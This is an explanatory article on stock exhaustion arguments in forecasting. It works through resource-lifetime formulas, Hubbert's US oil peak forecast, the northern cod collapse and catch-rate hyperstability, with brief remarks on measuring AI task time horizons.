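# Stock exhaustion arguments in forecasting: when an unchanged process stops giving the same result

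## How a trend can end when nothing about the process changes

Forecasters often use trend extrapolation, which means measuring a past rate of change and assuming it will continue. A stock exhaustion argument gives a reason to doubt such a forecast by claiming that the trend will end or reverse because the process behind it is using up something finite, even though the process itself does not change. For example, a pump running at a steady speed delivers the same flow every hour until the tank is dry. People have made arguments of this kind about minerals, fish and epidemics, and more recently about research ideas and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these predictions came true and others did not. The geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 forecast of US oil output came true at first but failed decades later.

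### Stock, draw rate, refill, boundary and grade

The stock is the finite quantity that the process uses up, such as recoverable oil, unsolved problems, or people who have not yet caught a disease. The draw rate is how much of the stock the process uses per year. Refill is whatever adds to the stock, such as regrowth or new discoveries.

The boundary of a stock is the rule for what counts as part of it, and changing that rule can greatly change how long the stock is expected to last. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that is "currently or potentially feasible" to extract, and reserves as the part that miners could extract economically at the time of the estimate. A higher price or a better technique therefore moves copper into the reserves without anyone finding a new deposit. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts world reserves at 980 million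 tons and mine output at 23 million tons a year, or about 43 years of supply. Flanagan also lists 1.5 billion tons of identified copper still in the ground and an estimated 3.5 billion tons of undiscovered copper. If the stock includes all of this copper, it would last more than 200 years at the current rate of mining.

Grade is the value or quality of the next unit the process takes. When people take the best units first, grade falls before the quantity runs short. Lower ore grades and some plant shutdowns affected copper production at several US mines in 2025, and Flanagan estimates that the country's copper mine output fell by 5% that year. US reserves still equalled 47 years of output.

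### Three reasons a trend breaks

A break in a trend is weak evidence that a stock has run out, because someone may have changed the process, or the measure may have stopped tracking what it stands for. The first wave of COVID-19 in Spain shows how easily these three explanations can be confused.

*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) describes Spain's first COVID-19 wave with a standard epidemic model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die, and adds a group of susceptible people in confinement. In the model, strong confinement makes infections fall. Under weak confinement, infections keep growing, but more slowly, until the disease runs short of susceptible people. Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020, imposed a strict lockdown three days later and shut non-essential businesses on 30 March. Active cases peaked around 18 April. Castro and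 colleagues judged that in most countries, even by July, infections were still few compared with the number of people left to infect. The Spanish peak therefore came from a change in the process, while the stock of susceptible people was still almost full. The case data were also open to doubt, because the model used diagnosed cases and assumed that these stayed proportional to all infections, most of which went undetected. A change in testing could have bent the case curve even if the disease was spreading as before.

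What happens next depends on why the trend ended. Infections can start growing again once a government lifts a lockdown, because the susceptible people are still there. A stock that has run out stays empty unless something refills it. If only the measurement has failed, the old trend may be continuing undetected.

A measure used in AI research recently reached its limit. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026,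 with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 test tasks were at least 16 hours long. If measured time horizons had stopped rising at that point, a shortage of long test tasks alone could have been the cause.

The scale is uneven even well inside its range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the same data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI systems. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This unevenness alone could make the plotted trend speed up or slow down.

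### Three ways to use up a stock of 100

Three invented processes, each with a stock of 100 units and no refill, show how differently exhaustion can look from outside.

A process draws 5 units a year from a stock of 100 units that is not replenished. Output stays flat for 20 years and then drops to zero. Because output is the same in year 19 as in year 2, a forecaster can predict the end only by measuring the stock.

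A search that finds 5% of the remaining stock each year, starting from 100 units, yields 5 units in the first year, 4.75 in the second, and less every year after that. The searchers are as skilled and as busy as before, but there is less left to find. After 20 years, about 36% of the stock remains (0.95^20), and the search never finds all of it.

Spread by contact works differently, because every unit already used helps to use the next. In an epidemic, infected people infect others. The usual description is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Its equation is

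y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the amount used so far, y′ is the draw rate, L is the whole stock and k is the initial growth rate. The bracket is the share of the stock still left. While that share is close to 1, the equation is practically that of exponential growth. As the stock shrinks, the bracket shrinks with it, and the draw rate peaks when exactly half the stock is gone.

The table shows how many units each process takes in selected years. The contact process starts with 1 unit already used and at first roughly doubles the total every year.

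| Year | Constant draw | Search of what is left | Spread by contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.7 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.9 | under 0.1 |
| 21 | 0 | 1.8 | under 0.1 |

After five years the three processes have used almost the same amount: 25, 23 and 24 units. Their futures have very little in common.

The logistic curve bends from the beginning, though people often treat spread by contact as exponential until about half the stock is gone. In this example it reaches 14 units after four years and 24 after five, compared with 16 and 32 under pure doubling. Gaps of that size are easy to miss in noisy data. Other S-shaped curves have no early bend. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs one that is purely exponential up to half its ceiling and only then slows. On such a curve, a process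 with a ceiling of 100 produces the same data up to 50 units as one with a ceiling of 1,000, so even perfect measurements up to that point could not tell them apart.

### How long a stock lasts when use keeps growing

Many real draws grow by some percentage every year, which makes the lifetime of the stock much shorter than intuition suggests. Let S be the stock, F the current yearly draw and g the growth rate of the draw. After t years the draw is Fe^(gt). Adding up all the draws from now until year T gives

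(F/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

The stock is empty when this total equals S. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the lifetime:

**T = (1/g) ln(1 + gS/F)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and S/F is the number of years the stock would last if use stayed constant. The physicist Albert Bartlett made this derivation well known in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), but later credited R. T. Robiscoe with publishing the formula first, in 1973.

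A stock that would last 100 years at constant use lasts only about 30 if use grows by 7% a year. Here gS/F is 7, and the natural logarithm of 1 + 7 is about 2.08, which divided by the growth rate of 0.07 gives about 30 years. After 20 years, 56% of the stock is left, but it will run out in less than ten more.

Doubling the stock extends its lifetime by only 9 years, to 39, since the logarithm of 15 is about 2.71. At 7% growth the draw doubles about every ten years, and doubling the stock can never add more than one of those doubling times. Halving the growth rate to 3.5% helps more, extending the original stock's lifetime to 43 years. A forecaster who is unsure of both numbers should probably worry more about the growth rate.

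When Bartlett first applied the formula to US coal, he got 44 years. He suspected a typing error, then a faulty calculator, but got 44 again when he worked it out with pencil and logarithm tables.

The best-known use of the formula is in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of whether population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. According to its table of minerals, copper reserves would last 36 years at constant use, 21 years if use kept growing at 4.6% a year, and 48 years with the same growth but five times the reserves. The corresponding figures for chromium are 420, 95 and 154 years.

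All of these numbers depend on Bartlett's stated assumption that use grows steadily until the last unit is gone and then falls abruptly to zero. Few markets behave like that. To allow for this, *The Limits to Growth* also presented a model in which poorer ores raise costs, better technology lowers them, and buyers switch to substitutes when the price climbs. For a mineral like chromium, use in this model rose and then declined, and mining all but ended after 125 years. Doubling the reserves delayed that by 20 years. The more realistic assumptions moved the date by decades, but a larger stock still had little effect on it.

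### Two opposite errors

One error is to extrapolate a trend past the point where the stock runs out. The clearest case is a constant draw, because 19 years of flat output seem to justify predicting the same for years 20 and 21. A subtler version is to quote how long a resource will last "at present rates of consumption" while planning for consumption to grow. Bartlett criticised business and industry leaders for doing this.

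Forecasters can also make the opposite error and predict an end that does not come. On the 1972 figures, copper reserves should have run out around 1991, or around 2018 if they were five times as large. According to the USGS, reserves were about 280 million tons in 1970, the world has mined some 712 million tons since then, and 980 million tons remained in reserve in 2024. Reserves behave like a working inventory because companies explore and evaluate deposits when they need them. The International Copper Study Group, in *Long Term Availability of Copper*, notes that since 1960 the world has always had, on average, about 38 years of reserves.

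The forecast was wrong about the draw rate as well as the stock. The 1972 figures imply that the world used a little under 8 million tons of copper in 1970. Output is now 23 million tons, which means average growth of about 2% a year. If use had grown at the forecast 4.6%, then by the lifetime formula even the much larger stock that miners have since extracted or identified as reserves would have been gone by about 2022.

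False alarms also come from fitting S-shaped curves to a trend that is still rising. Sandberg and colleagues explain that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, so the fitted turning point tends to fall close to the present. In a simulated outbreak, their estimated turning point moved later with each new forecast until the real one arrived. Better data would not fully solve the problem. Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own epidemic model, fitted the same model to the growth phase, and still got a wide range of possible futures.

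In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and dated the turning point to June 2025, eight months before their paper. They added that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, nonetheless ranks their curve first among forecasts that flattened too early, based on the next model to come out. It ranks second the solar power forecasts that levelled off year after year while installations kept growing.

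The essay advises forecasters to understand the process that generates a trend and, if they can't, to expect the trend to last about as long as it already has. That default is reasonable when they really don't know how the process works. But in year 19 of the constant draw, it predicts another 19 years when only one is left, so even a rough independent estimate of the stock is worth having.

Forecasts of AI progress are open to both errors because the trends they extend depend on computing power, training text and problems within reach, and the limits on these are uncertain and can move. Forecasts of jobs are open to the same errors. Employment can hold up while machines work through the tasks left to people, and then fall quickly. New tasks can also appear and keep people employed long after someone has declared that the work is running out.

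## US oil: a correct forecast that later failed

In March 1956 Hubbert, who worked for Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production would peak in about 1965, or in about 1970 if the country had a third more oil than he thought. Output was still rising. Americans had produced about 53 billion barrels since 1859, half of them in the previous 16 years. Production did peak in 1970, and by 2008 it had fallen by almost half. It then rose rapidly and passed the 1970 record in 2018.

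### How Hubbert made the forecast

Oil takes millions of years to form, so every barrel produced shrinks a stock that practically never refills. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, used this fact to narrow down the possible paths of future production. A graph of yearly output must start at zero and eventually return to zero, and the area under it is all the oil anyone will ever produce. A forecaster who knows that area, and how much of it past production has filled, has little freedom in drawing the rest of the curve.

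Hubbert based his total on other geologists' estimates. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had estimated that US land would yield 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. His total of 150 billion was close to the 144 billion he derived from a separate estimate by the geologist Wallace Pratt. The 150 billion included only oil that companies could extract with the methods of the time.

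Hubbert then drew the curve on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. A total of 150 billion barrels equalled six rectangles, and past production had filled just over two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to lie in the future, but it could not be far off because the remaining area also had to cover a long decline as the old fields slowly drained. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that differed much from one peaking in about 1965. Raising the total by a third delayed the peak only to about 1970, even though the extra 50 billion barrels equalled eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field. The delay was short for much the same reason that doubling a stock adds so little to its lifetime when use keeps growing.

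Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand. In later work he described cumulative output with the logistic curve:

**Q(t) = Q∞/(1 + ae^(−bt))**

Here Q(t) is all the oil produced by year t, Q∞ is the total that producers will ever extract, b is the initial growth rate, and a sets how far along the curve production starts. Yearly output is then bQ(1 − Q/Q∞), which peaks when Q is half of Q∞. This is the same equation as for spread by contact. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* sets out one justification for the equation, which treats Q as a rough measure of the size of the oil economy. A larger industry has more equipment and more customers, which raises output, but each new barrel is harder to get as less oil remains.

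The halfway rule gives nearly the same dates as the drawings. With a total of 150 billion barrels, the halfway point is 75 billion. Cumulative output was 52.5 billion at the start of 1956, so reaching the halfway point would take another 22.5 billion barrels, or about nine years at 2.5 billion a year. With a total of 200 billion, the rule puts the peak in the early 1970s.

### Reading the total from past output

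Geologists soon disagreed widely about the total. *Hubbert's model* (2005), by the energy consultant Alfred Cavallo in Oil & Gas Journal, reviews 14 estimates from 1956 to 1961. Half were between 145 and 200 billion barrels, but four were between 300 and 600 billion. With a total at the top of that range, production would not have peaked until almost 2000. Hubbert therefore looked for a way to estimate the total from the industry's own records.

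For a 1962 report to the National Academy of Sciences, M. King Hubbert fitted a logistic curve to US oil records. He estimated that total production would eventually reach 170 billion barrels (Q∞), with a growth parameter (b) of 0.0687 per year. On the fitted curve, production peaked in about 1967 at 2.9 billion barrels a year.

He later used a simpler method. Dividing the equation for yearly output by Q gives

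(yearly output)/Q = b − (b/Q∞)Q

which is a straight line. The forecaster plots yearly output divided by cumulative output on the vertical axis, and cumulative output on the horizontal axis. As producers use up the stock, the points move down and to the right. A line drawn through them and extended to zero meets the horizontal axis at Q∞.

Suppose yearly output is 4.85% of cumulative output when producers have extracted 50 billion barrels, and 2.83% when they have extracted 100 billion. The ratio has fallen by 2.02 percentage points over 50 billion barrels. At that pace it will reach zero after about another 70 billion, so total extraction will be about 170 billion barrels.

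### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The forecaster still has to guess the total with this method, because a slightly lower growth rate can make up for a much higher ceiling. The table compares cumulative output on two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 150 billion barrels and an initial growth rate of 7.9%, and the other with a ceiling of 300 billion and an initial growth rate of 7.4%.

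| Year | Ceiling of 150 billion | Ceiling of 300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| 30 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 40 | 66.6 | 72.9 |
| 50 | 95.4 | 120.3 |
| 60 | 119.0 | 174.8 |

For 30 years the two curves differ by less than 4%. When cumulative output is 20 billion barrels, it is growing by 6.8% a year on the first curve and 6.9% on the second. Small errors in old production statistics would hide the difference. But output peaks in year 43 on the first curve and in year 55 on the second, and the country with the later peak has twice as much oil.

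The same was true of US data. Cavallo refitted the logistic curve to the 1911–1961 production figures with ceilings from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The fit hardly changed, with r² (where 1 is a perfect fit) ranging only from 0.9946 to 0.9991. The best fit came from the lowest ceiling, which put the peak in 1964. Cavallo thinks forecasters in 1962 could rule this out using information from outside the curve. US wells were producing 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million if regulators had allowed it.

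Waiting for more data does not always solve the problem. *A critique of Hubbert's model* applies the straight-line method to world oil output from 1965 to 2016 and gets a total of about 1,740 billion barrels. A second way of fitting the same curve gives about 1,920 billion. It matches past output very well but implies that world output peaked in 2001, and output was still rising in 2016. By then the world had produced 1,423 billion barrels and had another 1,707 billion in proven reserves.

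Hubbert had better evidence than the fitted ceiling in the record of discoveries, because companies must find oil before they can pump it. In the 1962 study, cumulative production trailed cumulative discoveries by about ten and a half years. Discoveries had peaked in about 1957, so production should peak in about 1967 or 1968. Exploration was also yielding less. According to Cavallo, companies found about five large fields a year in the late 1940s but only about one a year in the 1950s. Hubbert later calculated that exploratory drilling had once found about 200 barrels of oil per foot, but only 8 by about 1980.

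### Peak, decline and recovery

US output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* points out that Hubbert's higher curve had the right year but put the peak too low, at about 3 billion. New fields in Alaska raised output for a while in the late 1970s, but the decline then continued until 2008, when the country produced 1.8 billion barrels.

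The recovery came from tight oil, which earlier drillers could not extract profitably. It is liquid oil trapped in shale and other rock that lets very little fluid through, so an ordinary well yields almost nothing. Companies learned to drill sideways along the rock layer and then crack it with high-pressure fluid (hydraulic fracturing, or fracking). Deming (2023) reports in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that US output reached 4.0 billion barrels in 2018 and 4.5 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure was more than 13 times the value on Hubbert's lower curve for that year and more than six times the value on his higher curve. By 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels in all, 39 billion more than the larger of his two totals.

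Output has kept growing since. In *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts 2025 output at a record 13.7 million barrels a day. That is about 5 billion barrels a year.

Hubbert's other forecasts did worse, and they had failed long before fracking became important. He expected US natural gas output to peak in about 1970 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year. It peaked in 1973, close to his date, but at 22.6 trillion. Gas output then declined but, like oil, later recovered, reaching a record 39 trillion cubic feet in 2025, according to the EIA.

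For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and a peak in about 2000 of about 12.5 billion barrels a year, two and a half times the 1956 rate. *A critique of Hubbert's model* shows that output passed this level in 1966 and reached 35 billion barrels in 2016. Cumulative output passed his assumed total in 2011. The modern figures include some liquids from natural gas that Hubbert left out, but these are far too small to explain a nearly threefold difference.

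Hubbert's success with the 1970 peak therefore looks partly lucky. He made several forecasts with the same method, and the others are much less famous.

### Was the model wrong from the start?

Deming argues that the single curve never had much predictive value. Hubbert had conceded in 1941 that a mineral's output can have several peaks, and a forecaster who sees one peak cannot know whether another will follow. Hubbert's 1956 paper includes the example of Illinois, where oil output peaked around 1910 and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 prospectors began using the seismograph to find oil beneath the glacial deposits that cover most of the state, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Ohio was Hubbert's example of a single peak followed by a slow decline, but its output in 2019 was higher than in the 1890s.

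Hubbert thought that such irregularities would cancel out in a country with thousands of fields. This is reasonable if new methods and discoveries arrive in different places at different times. But fracking opened up similar rock in several states within a few years, so national production came to resemble that of Illinois more than Hubbert had expected.

Hubbert was willing to predict another peak when geologists could tell him where the oil would come from. He forecast a third peak for Illinois, partly because nobody had yet explored the state's deeper rock. Nationally, he noted that producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground and that better techniques would eventually raise this share. He expected these techniques to slow the decline after the peak, but doubted that they could change the date of the peak much within 10 or 15 years. He was right about those 15 years,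 but had no estimate of what new techniques might do over the next 50.

Deming's criticism goes too far in one respect. Hubbert correctly dated a peak that most people at the time considered unrealistic, and the decline that followed lasted 38 years. Some of his opponents did much worse. Vincent McKelvey of the USGS supplied the official estimate of 590 billion barrels, which implied that output would keep rising until almost 2000.

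Hubbert's method also has experimental support. *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources* (Sterman and Richardson, 1983) tested it on artificial data from a simulation of the world's oil, in which the true total was known. The method could give an accurate estimate as early as 20 years before the peak. The rival method, which judges unexplored regions by their geological similarity to explored ones, gave totals that were too high. The simulation shows that Hubbert's method can work when there is a true total to find, but it doesn't show whether the real world has one that stays fixed for 50 years.

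Cavallo attributes the forecast's success mainly to the economic conditions of the time. Markets were stable, and demand grew by 4.7% a year in the 1950s and 3.9% in the 1960s. Cheap imports were available, so buyers did not need to push US producers towards costlier oil as domestic supply fell behind. With demand growing that fast, even a poor estimate of total recoverable oil gave a fairly good date for the peak. According to Cavallo, a total of 350 billion barrels would have delayed the peak by only 12 years, to 1982. Slower growth would have left more time for new technology or political change to upset the forecast.

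### The defence that Hubbert was right about his own stock

Hubbert's defenders say that his forecast was conditional. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert’s Curve Piqued Interest* presents it as a claim that US output would peak given the technology, discovery rate and estimated oil total of 1956. On this view, fracking did not refute him, because it added oil he had not tried to count. Defenders also say he knew about shale oil and left it out because it was uneconomic.

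Hubbert did know about one kind of shale. He listed about 1,000 billion barrels of potential oil in US oil shales, more than six times his estimate for crude oil, and kept it separate because production had barely begun. He wrote that the country could avoid running out of liquid fuel by making more from other fossil fuels. But this shale, most of it in Colorado, contains solid organic matter that turns into oil only when heated. The boom after 2008 came from tight oil, which is already liquid. The 1956 paper has no separate category for tight oil, so there is little reason to think that Hubbert considered it and judged it uneconomic. His definition excluded it anyway, because no method then in use could extract it in quantity.

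Hubbert's forecast can be defended as correct for the oil it counted, but only if tight oil is left out. He later made clear that his estimates covered conventional oil in the 48 contiguous states, without Alaska or shale. Leaving out Alaska is not enough, because the EIA reports that the onshore fields of those 48 states alone produced 11.3 million barrels a day in 2025, well above the 1970 peak for the whole country.

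The year 2008 is a fairer test because the tight oil boom had hardly started. On Hubbert's 1962 logistic curve, US output that year should have been about 0.6 billion barrels. Actual output was 1.8 billion, and Alaska accounts for only part of the gap. Even before output began to rise again, it had declined much more slowly than the curve implied, partly because companies were extracting more oil from old fields and drilling in deeper water.

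So the defence holds for the date of the peak but is weaker for what followed. It also makes the forecast less useful, because a statement about oil that companies could extract with 1956 methods can be true and still be of very little use to a refinery owner who wants to know about supplies in 2018.

### How price and technology move the boundary

Some economists had questioned the idea of a fixed total long before fracking. Erich Zimmermann wrote in 1933 that the word "resource" expresses an appraisal, which depends on what people want and what they can do. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez predicted that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low, because companies would improve their techniques and find more oil. He thought a government figure of 300 billion was reasonable, but that even this might seem conservative in 20 years. At about 5 billion barrels a year, cumulative US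 output will pass 300 billion in the mid-2030s.

Deming considers these critics vindicated. They were right that the boundary would move, but they could not say when, and it moved too late to prevent the peak that Hubbert had forecast. McKelvey wrote in 1959 that ingenuity could enlarge resources "to an unpredictable extent". Someone who accepted this in 1970 still could not have foreseen that output would fall for 38 years and then more than double in the next 11.

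Hubbert accepted that a higher price makes more oil worth extracting, but thought that people exaggerated the effect. He also pointed out that once it takes more energy to extract a barrel than the barrel contains, producing oil as a source of energy makes no sense at any price. The US industry has not reached this limit, and the limit alone is not enough to estimate how much oil the industry can extract before reaching it. Forecasts that AI developers will run out of training text face the same difficulty, because they depend on what counts as usable text.

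Recent forecasts show how strongly price affects output even over a year or two. In January 2026 the EIA expected US production to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. It assumed US crude would sell for about $52 a barrel in 2026 and $50 in 2027, according to JPT's *EIA Predicts Near-Term US Production To Remain Near 2025 Levels*. Both prices were below what many producers needed to cover their costs. In a March survey, oil executives put the break-even price at $63 to $69 in the two main parts of the Permian, the region of Texas and New Mexico that supplies almost half of US oil.

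Conflict in the Middle East then disrupted exports, and US crude averaged $84 a barrel from January to August. By October, the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) was forecasting US production of 14.3 million barrels a day for 2027, a million more than the EIA had forecast nine months earlier. The forecast rose largely because higher prices had made more of the same rock worth drilling.

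## Northern cod: steady catch rates over a collapsing stock

Unlike oil, which practically never refills, fish breed, so a fleet can take the same catch indefinitely if the population replaces what it takes. According to *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, by Schijns, Froese and colleagues, the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, known as northern cod, supported sustainable fishing for about 500 years. Industrial trawlers then ran the stock down within a few decades, but their catch rates stayed high until 1990. In 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs almost overnight (Forward 2026, *In cod we trust*).

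### From record catches to a moratorium

The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and foreign fleets took most of it. By 1978 it had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and cut foreign quotas, and the stock began to grow. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), estimated that by 1984 the stock weighed about 2.5 times its mid-1970s low.

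Baird and colleagues were government scientists who had helped to assess the stock, and their paper explains how the assessments went wrong. Assessors relied mainly on the commercial catch rate, which is the catch per unit of fishing effort (such as an hour of trawling), and on surveys by research vessels, which sampled the whole area, including places where fish were scarce. The commercial rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but the surveys always indicated a smaller stock. Assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two, although they had no particular reason to weight them equally.

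In 1987 scientists estimated the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later assessments cut the figure for the same period to about 60% of that. Errors this large are dangerous when managers set quotas as a share of the estimated stock. The standard target at the time was roughly 18% of the fish each year. If only 60% of the estimated fish exist, the same quota takes 30% of them.

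By early 1989 the scientists had found the mistake. Under the standard target, the revised estimate allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists expected to keep the stock at its current size for a year. The quota was still 190,000 tonnes in 1991. The spawning stock reached its lowest recorded level in 1995, three years after the fishery closed.

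### Why the catch rate stayed high

If boats fished at random, their catch rate would follow the stock closely. But skippers go where they expect to find fish, and when the remaining cod crowd into fewer places, a boat that finds them can fill its net almost as fast as before. Fisheries scientists describe this with the equation

**catch per unit of effort = qN^β**

where N is the size of the stock, q depends on the boats and their gear, and β determines how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If β is 1, the two fall in step. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which scientists call hyperstability.

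Suppose β is 0.3 and the stock falls by 90%. The catch per hour drops to 0.1^0.3 of its old value, or about half. This can happen if the fish retreat into a fifth of their former area. A tenth of the fish in a fifth of the area means half the density, and the catch rate of a trawler that works only inside that area reflects the density there.

Such a decline is especially easy to miss early on. When half the fish are gone, the catch rate has fallen by only 19%. An assessor who assumes that β is 1 will conclude that 81% of the stock remains.

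Survey records show this crowding in northern cod. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of research tows catching less than 100 kilograms rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while the share catching 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. But about 1.5% of tows caught more than 500 kilograms throughout those years, and these large catches disappeared only after 1992. A skipper who knew the best spots would have noticed little change while cod became scarce in the moderately good ones.

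In 1999 the fisheries scientists George Rose and David Kulka called the final crowding "hyperaggregation". It happened mainly in the south of the cod's range. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* reports that in the south even research surveys showed an increase while the stock as a whole declined. Independent data can therefore also mislead if they come only from places where the fish have gathered.

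Inshore fishermen, by contrast, reported in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* that their catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets over the 12 years before the moratorium. Traps and gillnets stay where they are set, so they cannot follow the fish offshore. The trap figure is open to dispute, because trap catches in many areas boomed until just before the moratorium. But official records also show gillnet catch rates falling in the south from the late 1980s.

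Forecasters can misjudge a stock if they measure success only where searchers are succeeding. A steady success rate shows that searchers can still find good places, but not how many are left. Estimating that number also requires sampling the places searchers have abandoned.

### How common is the pattern?

*Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* (Harley, Myers and Dunn, 2001) compared 297 series of commercial catch rates with independent survey data. It covered cod, flatfish, and the wider order of fish that includes cod. The average β ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, though simulations suggested these estimates were about 10% too high. Cod showed the least hyperstability, but 76% of the estimated distribution of β for cod still lay below 1.

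These averages are much less alarming than the example with β at 0.3. If β is 0.7, a 90% fall in the stock cuts the catch rate by 80%, which few people would overlook. Catch rates are more likely to hide a decline where fish gather predictably. *The illusion of plenty* describes two Californian bass fisheries in which anglers targeted spawning fish, and steady catch rates hid the collapse of both.

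Scientists still disagree about how far catch rates misled the northern cod assessments. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that β was between 0.4 and 0.5, and that reliance on catch rates was one of two main reasons for the overfishing. Murphy and Shelton (1997) reject this in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*. They worked for the government department that had made the assessments, and Murphy had co-written the 1991 account of the errors, so they were partly defending their own and their colleagues' work. But they make specific objections. They argue that the fleet changed when Canada took over the fishery in 1977, so a single curve fitted to data from both fleets fits neither, and that the catch rate stayed roughly proportional to the stock from 1978 to 1988. They blame the large overestimate of 1987 mainly on the 1986 research survey,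 whose result was far too high.

They do concede that from 1989 trawlers kept catch rates high by fishing small, dense groups of cod while the stock was shrinking, and that this added to the overestimates just before the moratorium. A later study, *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, also concludes that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years. It finds no evidence that a wrong assumption about β was a significant factor in the collapse.

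If Murphy and Shelton are right, the problem for a forecaster is in one way worse than a constant β, which assessors can correct for once they have estimated it. Someone who checked the catch rate against the stock in 1988 would have found ten years of fairly good agreement, just before the measure failed.

### How an overdrawn stock runs out

A stock that refills can also run out faster than simple division suggests, because fewer fish produce fewer young. Take an invented population of N units that could grow to at most 100, with a yearly refill of

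0.4N(1 − N/100)

This is the logistic equation again, with the population as the growing quantity. Refill is largest, at 10 units a year, when the population is 50 units. If a fleet starts at that point and takes 12 units every year, the fish run out in year 14. That is much sooner than the 25 years we get by dividing 50 by the initial overdraft of 2 units a year. The last column of the table shows the catch rate if β is 0.3.

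| Years elapsed | Fish left | Refill over the next year | Catch rate, % of start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 39.5 | 9.6 | 93 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 7.3 | 80 |
| 12 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 68 |
| 13 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 54 |

After ten years, more than half the fish are gone and fewer than four years remain, but the yearly catch hasn't changed and the catch rate has fallen by only a fifth. Delay also means a larger cut is needed. In year 5 the fleet could stop the decline by cutting its catch from 12 units to 9.6, but by year 10 it would have to cut to 7.3.

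### Overfishing, cold water or both?

In the invented example, only the number of fish changes. The real cod may also have started dying faster, in which case the collapse resulted partly from a change in the process.

The evidence that fishing caused the collapse is strong. For most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing killed cod aged five and over at a higher rate than natural causes did, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993 and found no general shortage of young fish, using a test that would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%. This weakens the explanation given by Baird and colleagues, who had blamed the decline of the late 1980s on unusually few young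 fish from 1983 and 1984. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, which covers 20 stocks, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman found that fishing had been very heavy in the years before the stocks collapsed.

Fishing alone does not easily explain why spawning cod kept declining until 1995. The department's model estimates that natural mortality among older cod rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. Without fishing, about 67% of fish would survive a year at a rate of 0.4, and 8% at 2.5. The sea was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed in 1991.

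Scientists cannot observe natural mortality directly, however. They infer it from the loss of fish that the recorded catch doesn't explain, so unreported catches and earlier overcounting can both inflate the estimate. Unreported inshore catches may have tripled by the late 1980s and early 1990s, though the 2026 model makes some allowance for unreported catch. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse of northern cod?*, point out that early analyses attributing the collapse to natural deaths had treated survey errors for different ages of fish as independent. If a survey overcounts every age at once, as the 1986 survey seems to have done, the extra fish later appear to have died.

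Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) note that cold water could also have made cod easier to catch by crowding them together, although large areas stayed warm enough for the fish even when the cold water was at its greatest extent.

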